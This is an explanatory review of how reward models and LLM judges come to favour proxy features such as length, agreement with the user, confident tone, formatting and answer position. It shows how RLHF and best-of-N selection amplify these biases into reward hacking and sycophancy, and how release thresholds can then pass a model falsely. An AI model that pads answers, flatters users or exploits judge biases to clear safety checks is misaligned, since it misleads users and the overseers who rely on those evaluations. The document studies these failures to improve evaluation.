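# Proxy features in reward models and the reliability of benchmark-based release thresholds

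## How AI models are scored in training and before release

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to an AI system's response, so that developers don't need a person to judge each one. The score can favour the wrong response. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gave one reward model several descriptions of Schrödinger's cat, the physics thought experiment. A short, correct description scored 4.48, while a longer one that named the wrong physical principle scored 4.66. Chatbots used to compare responses can also favour agreement with the user more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) had chatbots compare a plain answer with a version that agreed more eagerly with the user. They chose the agreeable version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

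Length and agreement are proxy features, which are surface properties of a response that raise its score without being quality itself. Developers use these scores at two points. During training, scores determine which behaviour to reinforce in the policy, the language model that developers are training or selecting. Before release, scores help developers decide whether the model is good enough to ship. In both cases, developers care about true quality, meaning whatever the score ought to measure, but can rarely observe it directly. They usually approximate it with careful human judgement, or with checkable correctness where a task has a right answer.

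### From comparisons to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a model on preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers take a model that already follows instructions, collect comparisons between pairs of responses, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and then train the original model, called the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established this procedure, OpenAI used comparisons on 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model and then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts.

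Labellers usually compare responses instead of scoring each one separately, mostly because people find it far easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one. A labeller sees a prompt with two responses and picks one, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-step scale with no option to tie, although training used only which response was preferred, not how strongly. If both responses are wrong, the labeller still picks one, and the dataset records it as the better response.

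A language model can also compare responses. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model reads two responses together with a written principle and selects the one that fits the principle better. AI comparisons are attractive partly because they are cheaper. Lambert puts a human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI comparison at under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise and a lot of bias. This matters because random errors by many labellers tend to cancel out as the dataset grows, but a bias that one model repeats in every label does not.

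To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Each response gets a score r, and the probability that a judge picks A over B is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. If the cat scores are read this way, the longer, wrong description has about a 54% chance of being the better one, so the error looks too small to matter.

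The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For each pair in the dataset, the training algorithm computes a loss, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. The loss is 0.69 if the two responses score equally, 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2.

The reward model's loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a reward of 4.66 has no meaning by itself, and a release rule requiring "a reward above 4.5" would be close to meaningless. The loss also doesn't account for why the labeller preferred a response, so any feature that helps predict the labeller's choice will lower the loss, whether that feature is accuracy or the number of bullet points.

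How much a reward model's reliance on style matters depends on how often the wrong response has the richer style. RM-Bench tests such cases by rewriting correct and incorrect responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on a widely used open dataset and ran it on this benchmark. The model scored the correct response higher 87.6% of the time when that response had the richer style, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4%, which is worse than chance, when the incorrect response had the richer style.

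### Training against the score

In each round of training with a reward model, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. There may be several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the signals for ChatGPT include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and that the choice and relative weighting of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

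Developers do not let the policy chase reward freely. They add a cost for moving away from the starting model, the KL penalty, so that the policy maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, π is the policy, and π_ref is the model it started from. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the policy often writes responses that the starting model would almost never write. β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

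Lambert derives an exact solution to this objective, which clarifies the role of β. The ideal policy's probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. In the cat example, the wrong description's reward was 0.18 higher than the correct one's. With β = 1, the ideal policy raises the odds of the wrong description against the correct one by a factor of about 1.2. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 6. A gap that looked negligible as a Bradley–Terry probability can therefore become a strong tendency once a policy trains against it. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, and the right β depends on the scale of the rewards, but the effect is in the same direction. The penalty also applies equally to every kind of drift, so it slows real improvement as much as padding.

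A cruder way to use a score is best-of-N, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. A developer draws N responses to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The third description in Liu and colleagues' cat example, which was short and wrong, scored 4.47. Best-of-3 on that set returns the long, wrong description because it has the highest score. Rejection sampling also fine-tunes the model on the selected responses, typically after drawing 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

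Reward models fitted to preferences are no longer the only source of reward. For open-ended tasks, developers now often write a rubric, a list of criteria specific to one prompt, and have a language model check the response against each item. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the final answer or run tests on the code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these as proxies for an objective that nobody observes directly. That seems right, although the proxies fail in different ways. A warm tone does not affect the result of a unit test, but the test is narrow and can pass an answer that the policy reached by guessing.

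### Judges, benchmarks and release thresholds

After training, developers test a model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the responses. If a prompt has a right answer, the rule can simply check whether the response matches it. Otherwise, the scorer is usually an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade or compare other models' outputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the common set-ups, in which a judge scores one response from 1 to 10, picks the better of two responses, or grades a response against a reference answer. A reference answer helps when the judge may lack the relevant facts. Results from paired comparisons are used to calculate a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins against another model.

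LLM judges and reward models both estimate how much somebody would approve of a response, but a judge usually outputs a verdict in words and a reward model a number.

In a 2025 account published after it withdrew a GPT-4o update that April, OpenAI said its checks before release included evaluations on fixed datasets, hands-on testing by experts, safety evaluations that could block a launch, checks for severe risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and small trials with real users. It described the dataset evaluations as a proxy for how useful the model is to its users.

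Some of these checks lead to a judgement call. Others work through a release threshold: a score, fixed in advance, that a model must reach or stay under if the developer is to release it without further measures. Thresholds come in kinds that have quite different logic, and it is worth keeping them apart because the dangerous direction of error is not the same for each. (The percentages below are illustrations and not any company's rules.)

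A quality floor requires a score above some level, such as winning at least 55% of comparisons against the current model. The danger is a score that is too high. If the judge overrates long answers and the new model writes longer ones, the new model can pass without being better, or even if it is worse. A score that is too low delays the release and may lead the developer to discard a good model.

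A release threshold can set a ceiling on bad behaviour, for example by requiring that violations, such as instructions for causing harm, make up less than 1% of responses. The danger with a ceiling is that the measured rate may be lower than the true rate. The judge's detection rate, the share of bad responses that it marks as bad, matters most because every violation it misses lowers the measured rate. Its false-alarm rate, the share of good responses that it marks as bad, has the opposite effect and can hold back a model that was fine. Proxy features can also lower the measured rate. If a courteous, confident tone makes a judge less likely to flag a response, a policy that has learned that tone will appear to violate the rules less often than it does.

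With a capability trigger, a high score leads to extra safeguards but does not necessarily stop the release. For example, a developer might tighten access controls on any model that can complete more than 20% of a set of cyberattack exercises. A score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, which only leads to unnecessary safeguards. A score may be too low because the testers failed to draw out an ability that the model has, or because the grader marked a terse but working solution as a failure.

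Any of these rules can lead to false clearance, where a model passes without meeting the requirement behind the threshold. No single judge setting reduces this risk for every rule. Harsher marking makes a quality floor safer but makes a capability trigger less safe, because a capable model then looks weaker than it is.

### When both scores err in the same way

The central difficulty is that the training score and the release score are both substitutes for true quality, and they can be wrong in the same way. A toy model shows why that is worse than both simply being inaccurate. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality, q, and some weight on a proxy feature, f:

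training score = q + a·f

release score = q + b·f

If f is easier to raise than q (and adding a paragraph is usually easier than learning more physics), much of the increase in the training score will come through f. The release score then rises by b times the change in f, even if q has not changed. A flat release score would alert the developer to the problem if b were zero, but when a and b are both positive, the score rises as if the model had improved. Adding more test prompts will not help, because the error is systematic rather than random.

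The general problem is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target. In the toy model, the release score becomes unreliable even if nobody trains on it, as long as it shares a proxy feature with the score that people did train on.

Sometimes the same model judges outputs in both training and testing. *MatrixReward* (2026) uses the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to supply the reward during training and to judge outputs on all four test benchmarks. The trained model may well have improved, but that judge's scores would be expected to rise both from better writing and from writing that suits the judge's particular tastes, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

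A test that differs from the reward can reveal damage caused by training on that reward. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on rubric rewards lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench-consensus, a test of answers to health questions, from 54.1 to 26.0, and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 62.5 to 29.5. A developer who looked only at the rubric score would have had no reason to suspect either drop. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, raised the two scores to 66.3 and 75.6, so further training did not inevitably lower them.

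In most real cases, a judge model probably shares some of a reward model's faults but not others. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models and three commercial chatbots on pairs of responses that differed mainly in one surface feature, and compared their choices with the majority view of three people. Both the reward models and the chatbots chose vague answers full of broad claims far more often than people did. The reward models favoured flattering, agreeable answers about as often as people did, but the chatbots favoured them much more often. The chatbots date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current judges. Even so, the results suggest that a developer needs to check features one at a time to know which faults a judge shares with a reward model.

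## How reward models learn to value length, agreement and confidence

Reward models learn proxy features from the comparisons they are trained on. A feature gains weight if winning responses tend to have more of it than losing ones, a neural network can detect it easily, and nothing in the dataset separates it from quality. Length meets all three conditions.

### From a correlation to a coefficient

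Suppose that the two answers in every pair differ in length by one unit, say 100 words, and that the longer answer wins 65% of the time. Take a reward model that sees only length and scores each answer at w times its length. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the longer answer's chance of winning is σ(w), so the average loss is

−0.65 · log σ(w) − 0.35 · log σ(−w)

The loss is lowest when σ(w) matches the observed 65%, which happens at w = ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. This model agrees with the labellers on 65% of pairs without using the content of either answer. The loss falls only from 0.693 to 0.647, but even a small reduction is enough for the training algorithm to increase w.

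The coefficient then applies to answers of any length. If one answer is five units longer than another, its score is 3.1 higher and the formula gives it a 96% chance of winning, even though no labeller compared answers that differed so much in length. Real reward models are more complicated than a straight line, but they also have to score responses unlike those in their training data.

Labellers who don't care about length can produce the same 65%. Suppose they pick the better answer 75% of the time, and the longer answer is the better one in 80% of pairs. The longer answer then wins 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of the time. A reward model that measured quality perfectly would gain nothing from using length here, but one that often misjudges quality can lower its loss by using length as a clue. Length is also far easier for a network to measure than the correctness of a proof.

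In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) describe the general case for a simplified, linear model. They study direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model but uses the same kind of logistic loss. They split the difference between a winning and a losing response into a core part, Δc, which the preference really depends on, and a spurious part, Δs. Training puts weight on spurious features if winners have more or less of them than losers on average (the mean of Δs is not zero), or if Δs correlates with Δc, which they call leakage. Both conditions are properties of the distribution that the pairs come from, so more pairs of the same kind don't remove the problem. In the length example, going from a thousand pairs to a million would only make the estimate of the 0.62 more precise.

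A reward model also has to compress accuracy, tone, safety and much else into a single score. Wang and colleagues argue that only easily measured features, such as verbosity, deference and formatting, survive.

### Why longer answers win

Labellers may treat length as a sign of effort, particularly if they are short of time or don't know the subject. Detail can also make a response better, since a proof with a missing step is worse than a complete one. Some of the imbalance towards longer responses comes from how developers put the comparison pairs together, rather than from anyone's judgement.

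*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports how often choosing the longer response picks the preferred one in three datasets. The rate is 55.7% on WebGPT, where people compared long answers to general questions, and 59.6% on a set from the technical forum Stack Exchange, where the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes. It is highest, at 63.1%, on RLCD, the only one of the three with no raters. A language model wrote both RLCD responses, and the rejected one came from a prompt with an added instruction, such as to be unhelpful.

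The reward models depended on length much more heavily than one would expect from the seemingly mild imbalances in their training data. Singhal and colleagues drew eight responses to each prompt and measured the correlation between length and reward. The correlation was highest on WebGPT (0.72), the dataset with the weakest imbalance, followed by RLCD (0.67) and Stack Exchange (0.55).

To find out why, they tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the reward model learned little from them. When it did become confident, it usually scored the longer answer higher, both in the pairs it got right and in those it got wrong. A small set of easy examples seems to have shaped the scores.

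Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, this eliminated the correlation between length and reward, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance, which suggests the original model had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing, so how often the longer answer wins does not show everything a reward model can learn about length.

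Singhal and colleagues also trained policies without a reward model, using a formula that gave the highest reward for hitting a target length. These policies beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack Exchange and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained with the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. The language models that judged these comparisons may have favoured length, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave even longer text than the length formula did, yet won only 48% and 52%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

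Finally, they compared the rewards of responses of similar length before and after ordinary training. Only 2% of the total gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange, and the rest came from longer responses.

### Testing length at equal correctness

Those experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and developers have since tried to remove length bias from their training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. Four were recent and close to the best available, three from the AI company Skywork and one from the research institute AllenAI. The fifth was an older model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, built on a small network called DeBERTa.

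Their length test uses grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. They had a language model attempt each problem 100 times, then sampled one correct and one incorrect attempt, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. They asked the same model to rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length with the same answer, and these rewrites averaged 477 words. Each problem then had a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect answer of ordinary length. The table gives the share of problems on which each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

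| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The older model can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones when they have similar lengths, but it gets the best result of all five models when the correct answer is the long one. A developer who tested only with verbose correct answers would have picked the worst reward model of the five. The four newer models, by contrast, more often rank a wrong answer first when the correct one is long. Their developers curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create a bias against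 it.

One objection is that length is often informative. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be legitimate to optimise for length, because longer answers can contain more information. If longer answers are better on average, a reward model that ignored length would discard evidence of quality.

Fein and colleagues argue that length should make no difference to the reward when correctness stays the same, so that verbosity alone never puts a wrong answer ahead of a right one. The first part is debatable, since many readers would prefer a correct solution of 171 words to an equally correct one of 477. The second part is much harder to dispute. The table tests only the second part, because every comparison is between a right answer and a wrong one.

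The correlation between reward and length does not reliably reveal this fault. On RewardBench 2, a general test set for reward models, rewards rose with length for all five models, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.61. AllenAI's model had a correlation of 0.37 there, yet it lost 25 points in the maths test when the correct answer became longer. When a test set mixes different prompts, the correlation may partly reflect real differences in quality or differences between the prompts.

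The penalty on verbose answers may also be narrower than the table suggests. Among 64 ordinary responses to the same maths problem, the newer models' rewards had almost no correlation with length (between −0.02 and 0.03). A policy might rarely write answers padded to nearly three times their original length. The method also requires answers that a tester can check. In open-ended advice, an extra paragraph changes the content as well as the length, and nobody has an equally reliable way to hold quality constant.

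### Formatting and turns of phrase

In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, models chose structured responses, such as those with lists, 89.5% of the time, but verbose ones only 60.1% of the time. They also found that, in the training data of widely used reward models, features like these were noticeably imbalanced between the responses people had chosen and the ones they had rejected. The coefficient example requires such an imbalance. The finding also fits the RM-Bench results, where richer formatting on the wrong answer pushed a reward model's accuracy below chance.

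Developers can look for known style features such as lists and bold text, but others are harder to anticipate. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) studied the phrase "rather than" in papers on language processing. The phrase appeared 0.13 times per thousand words in 2019 and 0.99 in 2026. It was even more frequent in papers that GPT models wrote from the same titles and abstracts. Raters in open preference datasets favoured responses with the phrase, and so did open reward models.

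Two experienced researchers judged the examples without knowing which year each came from. They found about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying and almost none of the 2019 uses. At the 2026 rate, a 7,000-word paper contains about seven uses, and about half of the 2026 papers had at least one that annoyed a given researcher.

Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that pairwise comparison itself is partly responsible. A phrase that rules out an alternative can look careful and precise in a single response. The problem is its repetition, which a labeller comparing two short responses doesn't see. If they are right, more careful labellers wouldn't fix this, because the repetition isn't visible in a single comparison.

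### Agreement with the user

The link between preference data and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, became a standard explanation after Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, and had GPT-4 compare the responses on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful or matched the user's beliefs. They then predicted the human choice with

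P(A beats B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1, 0 or −1, depending on which response has more of the feature, and each α is a learned weight, like the 0.62 for length. This formula predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24, so the preference for agreement in the data was moderate.

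Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, then compared the model's scores for correct responses and for persuasive, sycophantic responses that agreed with the user. The model scored the sycophantic response higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, the model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time.

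The comparison behind the 95% figure mixes agreement with persuasiveness and detail, because the bare corrections gave no details, while the sycophantic responses were the best of 4,096 attempts according to a related reward model. The 45% figure is better evidence about agreement because both responses argued for their position. Crowd workers also became less reliable on the harder misconceptions, even though they didn't hold the false beliefs themselves. They couldn't use fact-checking tools, so the experiment partly measured how well non-experts can tell a good argument from a bad one.

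Selecting responses with this reward model could still reduce sycophancy, because it scored truthful responses above sycophantic ones more often than not. But when Sharma and colleagues used it to choose among 4,096 responses from a model they had prompted to be sycophantic, about 75% of the selected responses to the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. If a perfect judge had chosen from the same responses, about 25% would have been sycophantic.

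Agreement is only a fault when the user is wrong, and the 2023 regression did not sort the pairs by whether the user was right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label each user's claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and to rate how far each response agreed with it. Its main measure is the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less. The gap was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the most common outcome was no difference in agreement between the two responses.

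In HH-RLHF, the dataset behind the 2023 result, the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and only 3.4 for invalid claims about morals or relationships. Its labellers seem to have rewarded agreement mostly when the claim was valid. Chatbot Arena looks worse, with a gap of 23.4 points for the same kind of invalid claim and 14.2 for valid factual claims. In Community Alignment, the gap for those invalid claims was −2.3 points.

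Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to how each project collected its pairs. HH-RLHF used crowd workers paid to act as the user. Chatbot Arena records real users' votes on answers to their own questions, as thumbs-up buttons do. Community Alignment collected judgments from people in five countries for a study of differing values. People are plausibly most forgiving of flattery when it is aimed at them, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses.

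A reward model can learn to value agreement even if labellers reward it only when the user is right. If most users in the data are right, agreement predicts which response labellers prefer, and a reward model that can't always check the user's claim will give some weight to agreement itself. This is the same kind of leakage that occurs with length.

Developers can also write a preference for agreement into their instructions, even unintentionally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model against rubrics that either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising those values had produced inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often than playing them down. The team had picked values likely to show an effect. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

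The test by Fein and colleagues shows how much of this reaches current reward models. They used multiple-choice questions on maths, general knowledge and reasoning, and kept only those that a reward model answered correctly on its own, by giving the right option the highest score. Then they added a line to the prompt in which the user suggests an answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models switched to it between 24% and 63% of the time:

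| Reward model | Follows a wrong suggestion | Follows a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Every reward model had already picked the right option without help, so ignorance does not explain the first column well. AllenAI's model has the best figure in the second column and nearly the worst in the first, as we would expect if it weighted agreement heavily in its own right. The two kinds of agreement are also hard to separate inside the models. When Fein and colleagues tried to subtract the bias, the models lost useful agreement as well.

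### Confidence

People hedge when they are unsure, so a hedge is a reasonable clue that an answer is wrong. Preference data could therefore teach a reward model to penalise hedging even if labellers had no preference for confident answers. This becomes a problem when the penalty is so large that a confident wrong answer scores higher than a hedged correct one.

Fein and colleagues tested how reward models respond to confidence by starting some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and others with "The answer is". A sound reward model should rank a confident correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer last. When the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models. The older DeBERTa model lost 9.4 points, and the newer ones lost between 22.6 and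 30.6. On the multiple-choice version of GSM8K, all five models scored a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time.

The four newer models also reversed the bottom of the ranking. On the same maths questions, they scored a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one less than 6% of the time. A policy trained on such scores would receive more reward for stating a wrong answer confidently than for hedging it. The pattern varied by subject, though. On PlausibleQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, AllenAI's model scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

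Even on the maths questions they got wrong, the four newer reward models preferred the direct version of the correct answer to the hedged one at least 99% of the time. Fein and colleagues also attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to correct answers and checked whether each reward model favoured higher confidence on questions it could answer. The highest correlation was 0.35, and the DeBERTa model's was essentially zero.

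### Answer order and familiar styles

Some proxy features, such as the position of an answer in a list, don't reflect any preference a labeller would recognise. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option between positions A, B, C and D and measured how much accuracy changed. On maths questions, the standard deviation across positions was 27.7 points for the DeBERTa model and between 7.6 and 17.2 for the newer ones. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the newer models varied by only 0.8 to 5.3 points. The older model favoured the last option, while the newer ones tended to favour the first over the last. Developers rarely train reward models on multiple-choice questions, so this may matter little for ordinary chat, but the effect also appeared when the options were written into a normal sentence. In that format, the accuracy of Skywork's Llama model on maths differed by 24.3 points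 depending on whether the correct answer came first or last.

Reward models may also favour the writing style of particular language models. To test this, Fein and colleagues took 4,800 responses from 24 language models and calculated how likely each response was under each of ten language models, compared with the median of the other nine. A high value means that the text is especially typical of that model. They then correlated these values with the rewards. The correlations were weak on average, about 0.1 in absolute size for each reward model. The values for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Alibaba, had the highest correlation with reward for all five reward models, between 0.18 and 0.37.

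Fein and colleagues suspect that reward models have learned the styles of language models common in preference datasets. The evidence is weaker than for length or hedging, because the test does not hold quality constant. If Qwen2.5 writes better answers than the other nine models, text that resembles its output may deserve a higher score. The DeBERTa reward model also dates from 2023, before Qwen2.5 existed, so it can't have learned Qwen2.5's style from its training data. It must have responded to something else, such as quality or habits that Qwen2.5 shares with earlier models.

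## How optimisation widens the gap between score and quality

The reward model in the length example adds 0.62 to the score for every extra 100 words, which is only a mild bias toward length. A policy trained against this score can develop a much stronger one.

### From a mild preference to a strong one

Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy weights each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. An extra 100 words adds 0.62 to the reward, which multiplies a response's starting odds against a shorter one by about 1.9 at β = 1 and about 490 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, an extra 200 words multiplies those odds by about 240,000.

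The effect has a limit because very long responses are rare to begin with. Suppose that length has no effect on quality and that the starting model's answers have normally distributed lengths, with a mean of 300 words and a standard deviation of 100. Multiplying a normal distribution by an exponential moves its mean without changing its spread. Here the mean moves by 6.2 standard deviations, so the ideal policy's answers average 920 words. The KL divergence is 6.2²/2, or about 19 nats (units based on natural logarithms). At β = 0.1 the penalty is 1.9, but the longer answers add 3.8 to the reward, so the policy still gains from padding. Real reward models don't add the same reward for every extra word, but the example shows that a KL penalty can allow a large drift that doesn't improve quality.

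Both the size and the order of the rewards matter here. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies. Benchmarks that only count correct rankings, such as RM-Bench, do not measure this difference.

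### Selecting on a noisy score

A score can mislead under selection even if it has no bias towards any feature. Suppose that

score = q + e

where q is true quality, e is random error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 returns a response with an expected score of about 2.5. Quality and error contribute equally to high scores, so the expected quality is only about 1.25. Anyone who read the score as quality would overstate the gain by a factor of two. A perfect scorer would have found a response with a quality of 1.77.

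Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. With both means at zero,

E[q | score = s] = s · Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e))

If the error were independent of quality and had three times its variance, quality would account for only a quarter of the variance in scores. The same arithmetic applies when a developer picks the best of 16 finished models by a noisy test score.

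In this model, expected quality rises more slowly than the expected score as the number of samples grows, but it never falls. Best-of-1,000 has an expected score of 4.58 and an expected quality of 2.29, which is still better than best-of-16. Independent normal noise can explain why quality is lower than the score suggests, but a decline in quality must have another cause.

### What makes quality fall

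One possibility is a feature that helps in moderation and does harm in excess. Let f be length, in standard deviations from the average, and suppose that

score = q + f

true quality = q + f − f²

Near f = 0, a little more length improves the answer and raises the score at the right rate. But the benefit peaks when length is half a standard deviation above average, while the score keeps rising. The table gives the expected gain over a single random draw, with q and f independent and normal with variance 1. For comparison, the third column uses the earlier model, in which the score's second part is pure noise.

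| Responses drawn | Gain in score | Gain in quality, pure noise | Gain in quality, harmful excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.18 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.29 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.23 |

In the last column, selection from 4 draws looks better than it does under pure noise, because moderate length is a real benefit. But with 1,000 draws, the selected response is on average worse than a random one. A developer who tested only small numbers of draws would not see this.

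The error may instead be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. (Formally, the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t.) *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can then fail completely, because some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward and stay arbitrarily close to the starting model, yet are no better than it.

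To illustrate the proof, suppose the probability of an error above t is t⁻³, so one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that writes such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the starting model raises its average score by about 15. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.15 nats, and 99% of its responses are as good as before. If the error were normally distributed with variance 1, responses with errors above 1,000 would be so rare that the same change would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

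Kwa and colleagues show that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found none. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chatbot were roughly normal, although its scores for random strings of text were harder to classify. The researchers then searched for strings that Starling would give an extreme reward. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward, though a stronger search might do better.

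Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes quality rise without limit. Since optimising against reward models does lower quality in practice, they think the most likely explanation is that error depends on quality. It can do so even if it averages out to zero. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but its scores for mediocre ones are noisy, with errors that average out to zero. The highest scores would then go almost entirely to mediocre responses with large positive errors.

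### Measuring the curve

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the rise and fall. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train and check smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the gold model.

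The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R followed

best-of-N: R = d(α − γd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − γ log d)

Here α governs the early gain and γ the decline. In both formulas, the gain peaks and then falls back to zero, at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-N and about seven times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted results up to N = 60,000.

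The gold score declined more slowly with larger reward models, and more preference data also helped. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training early would, but did not measurably improve it at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

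They attribute most of the decline to reward models extrapolating beyond their training data, for example by rewarding ever longer answers.

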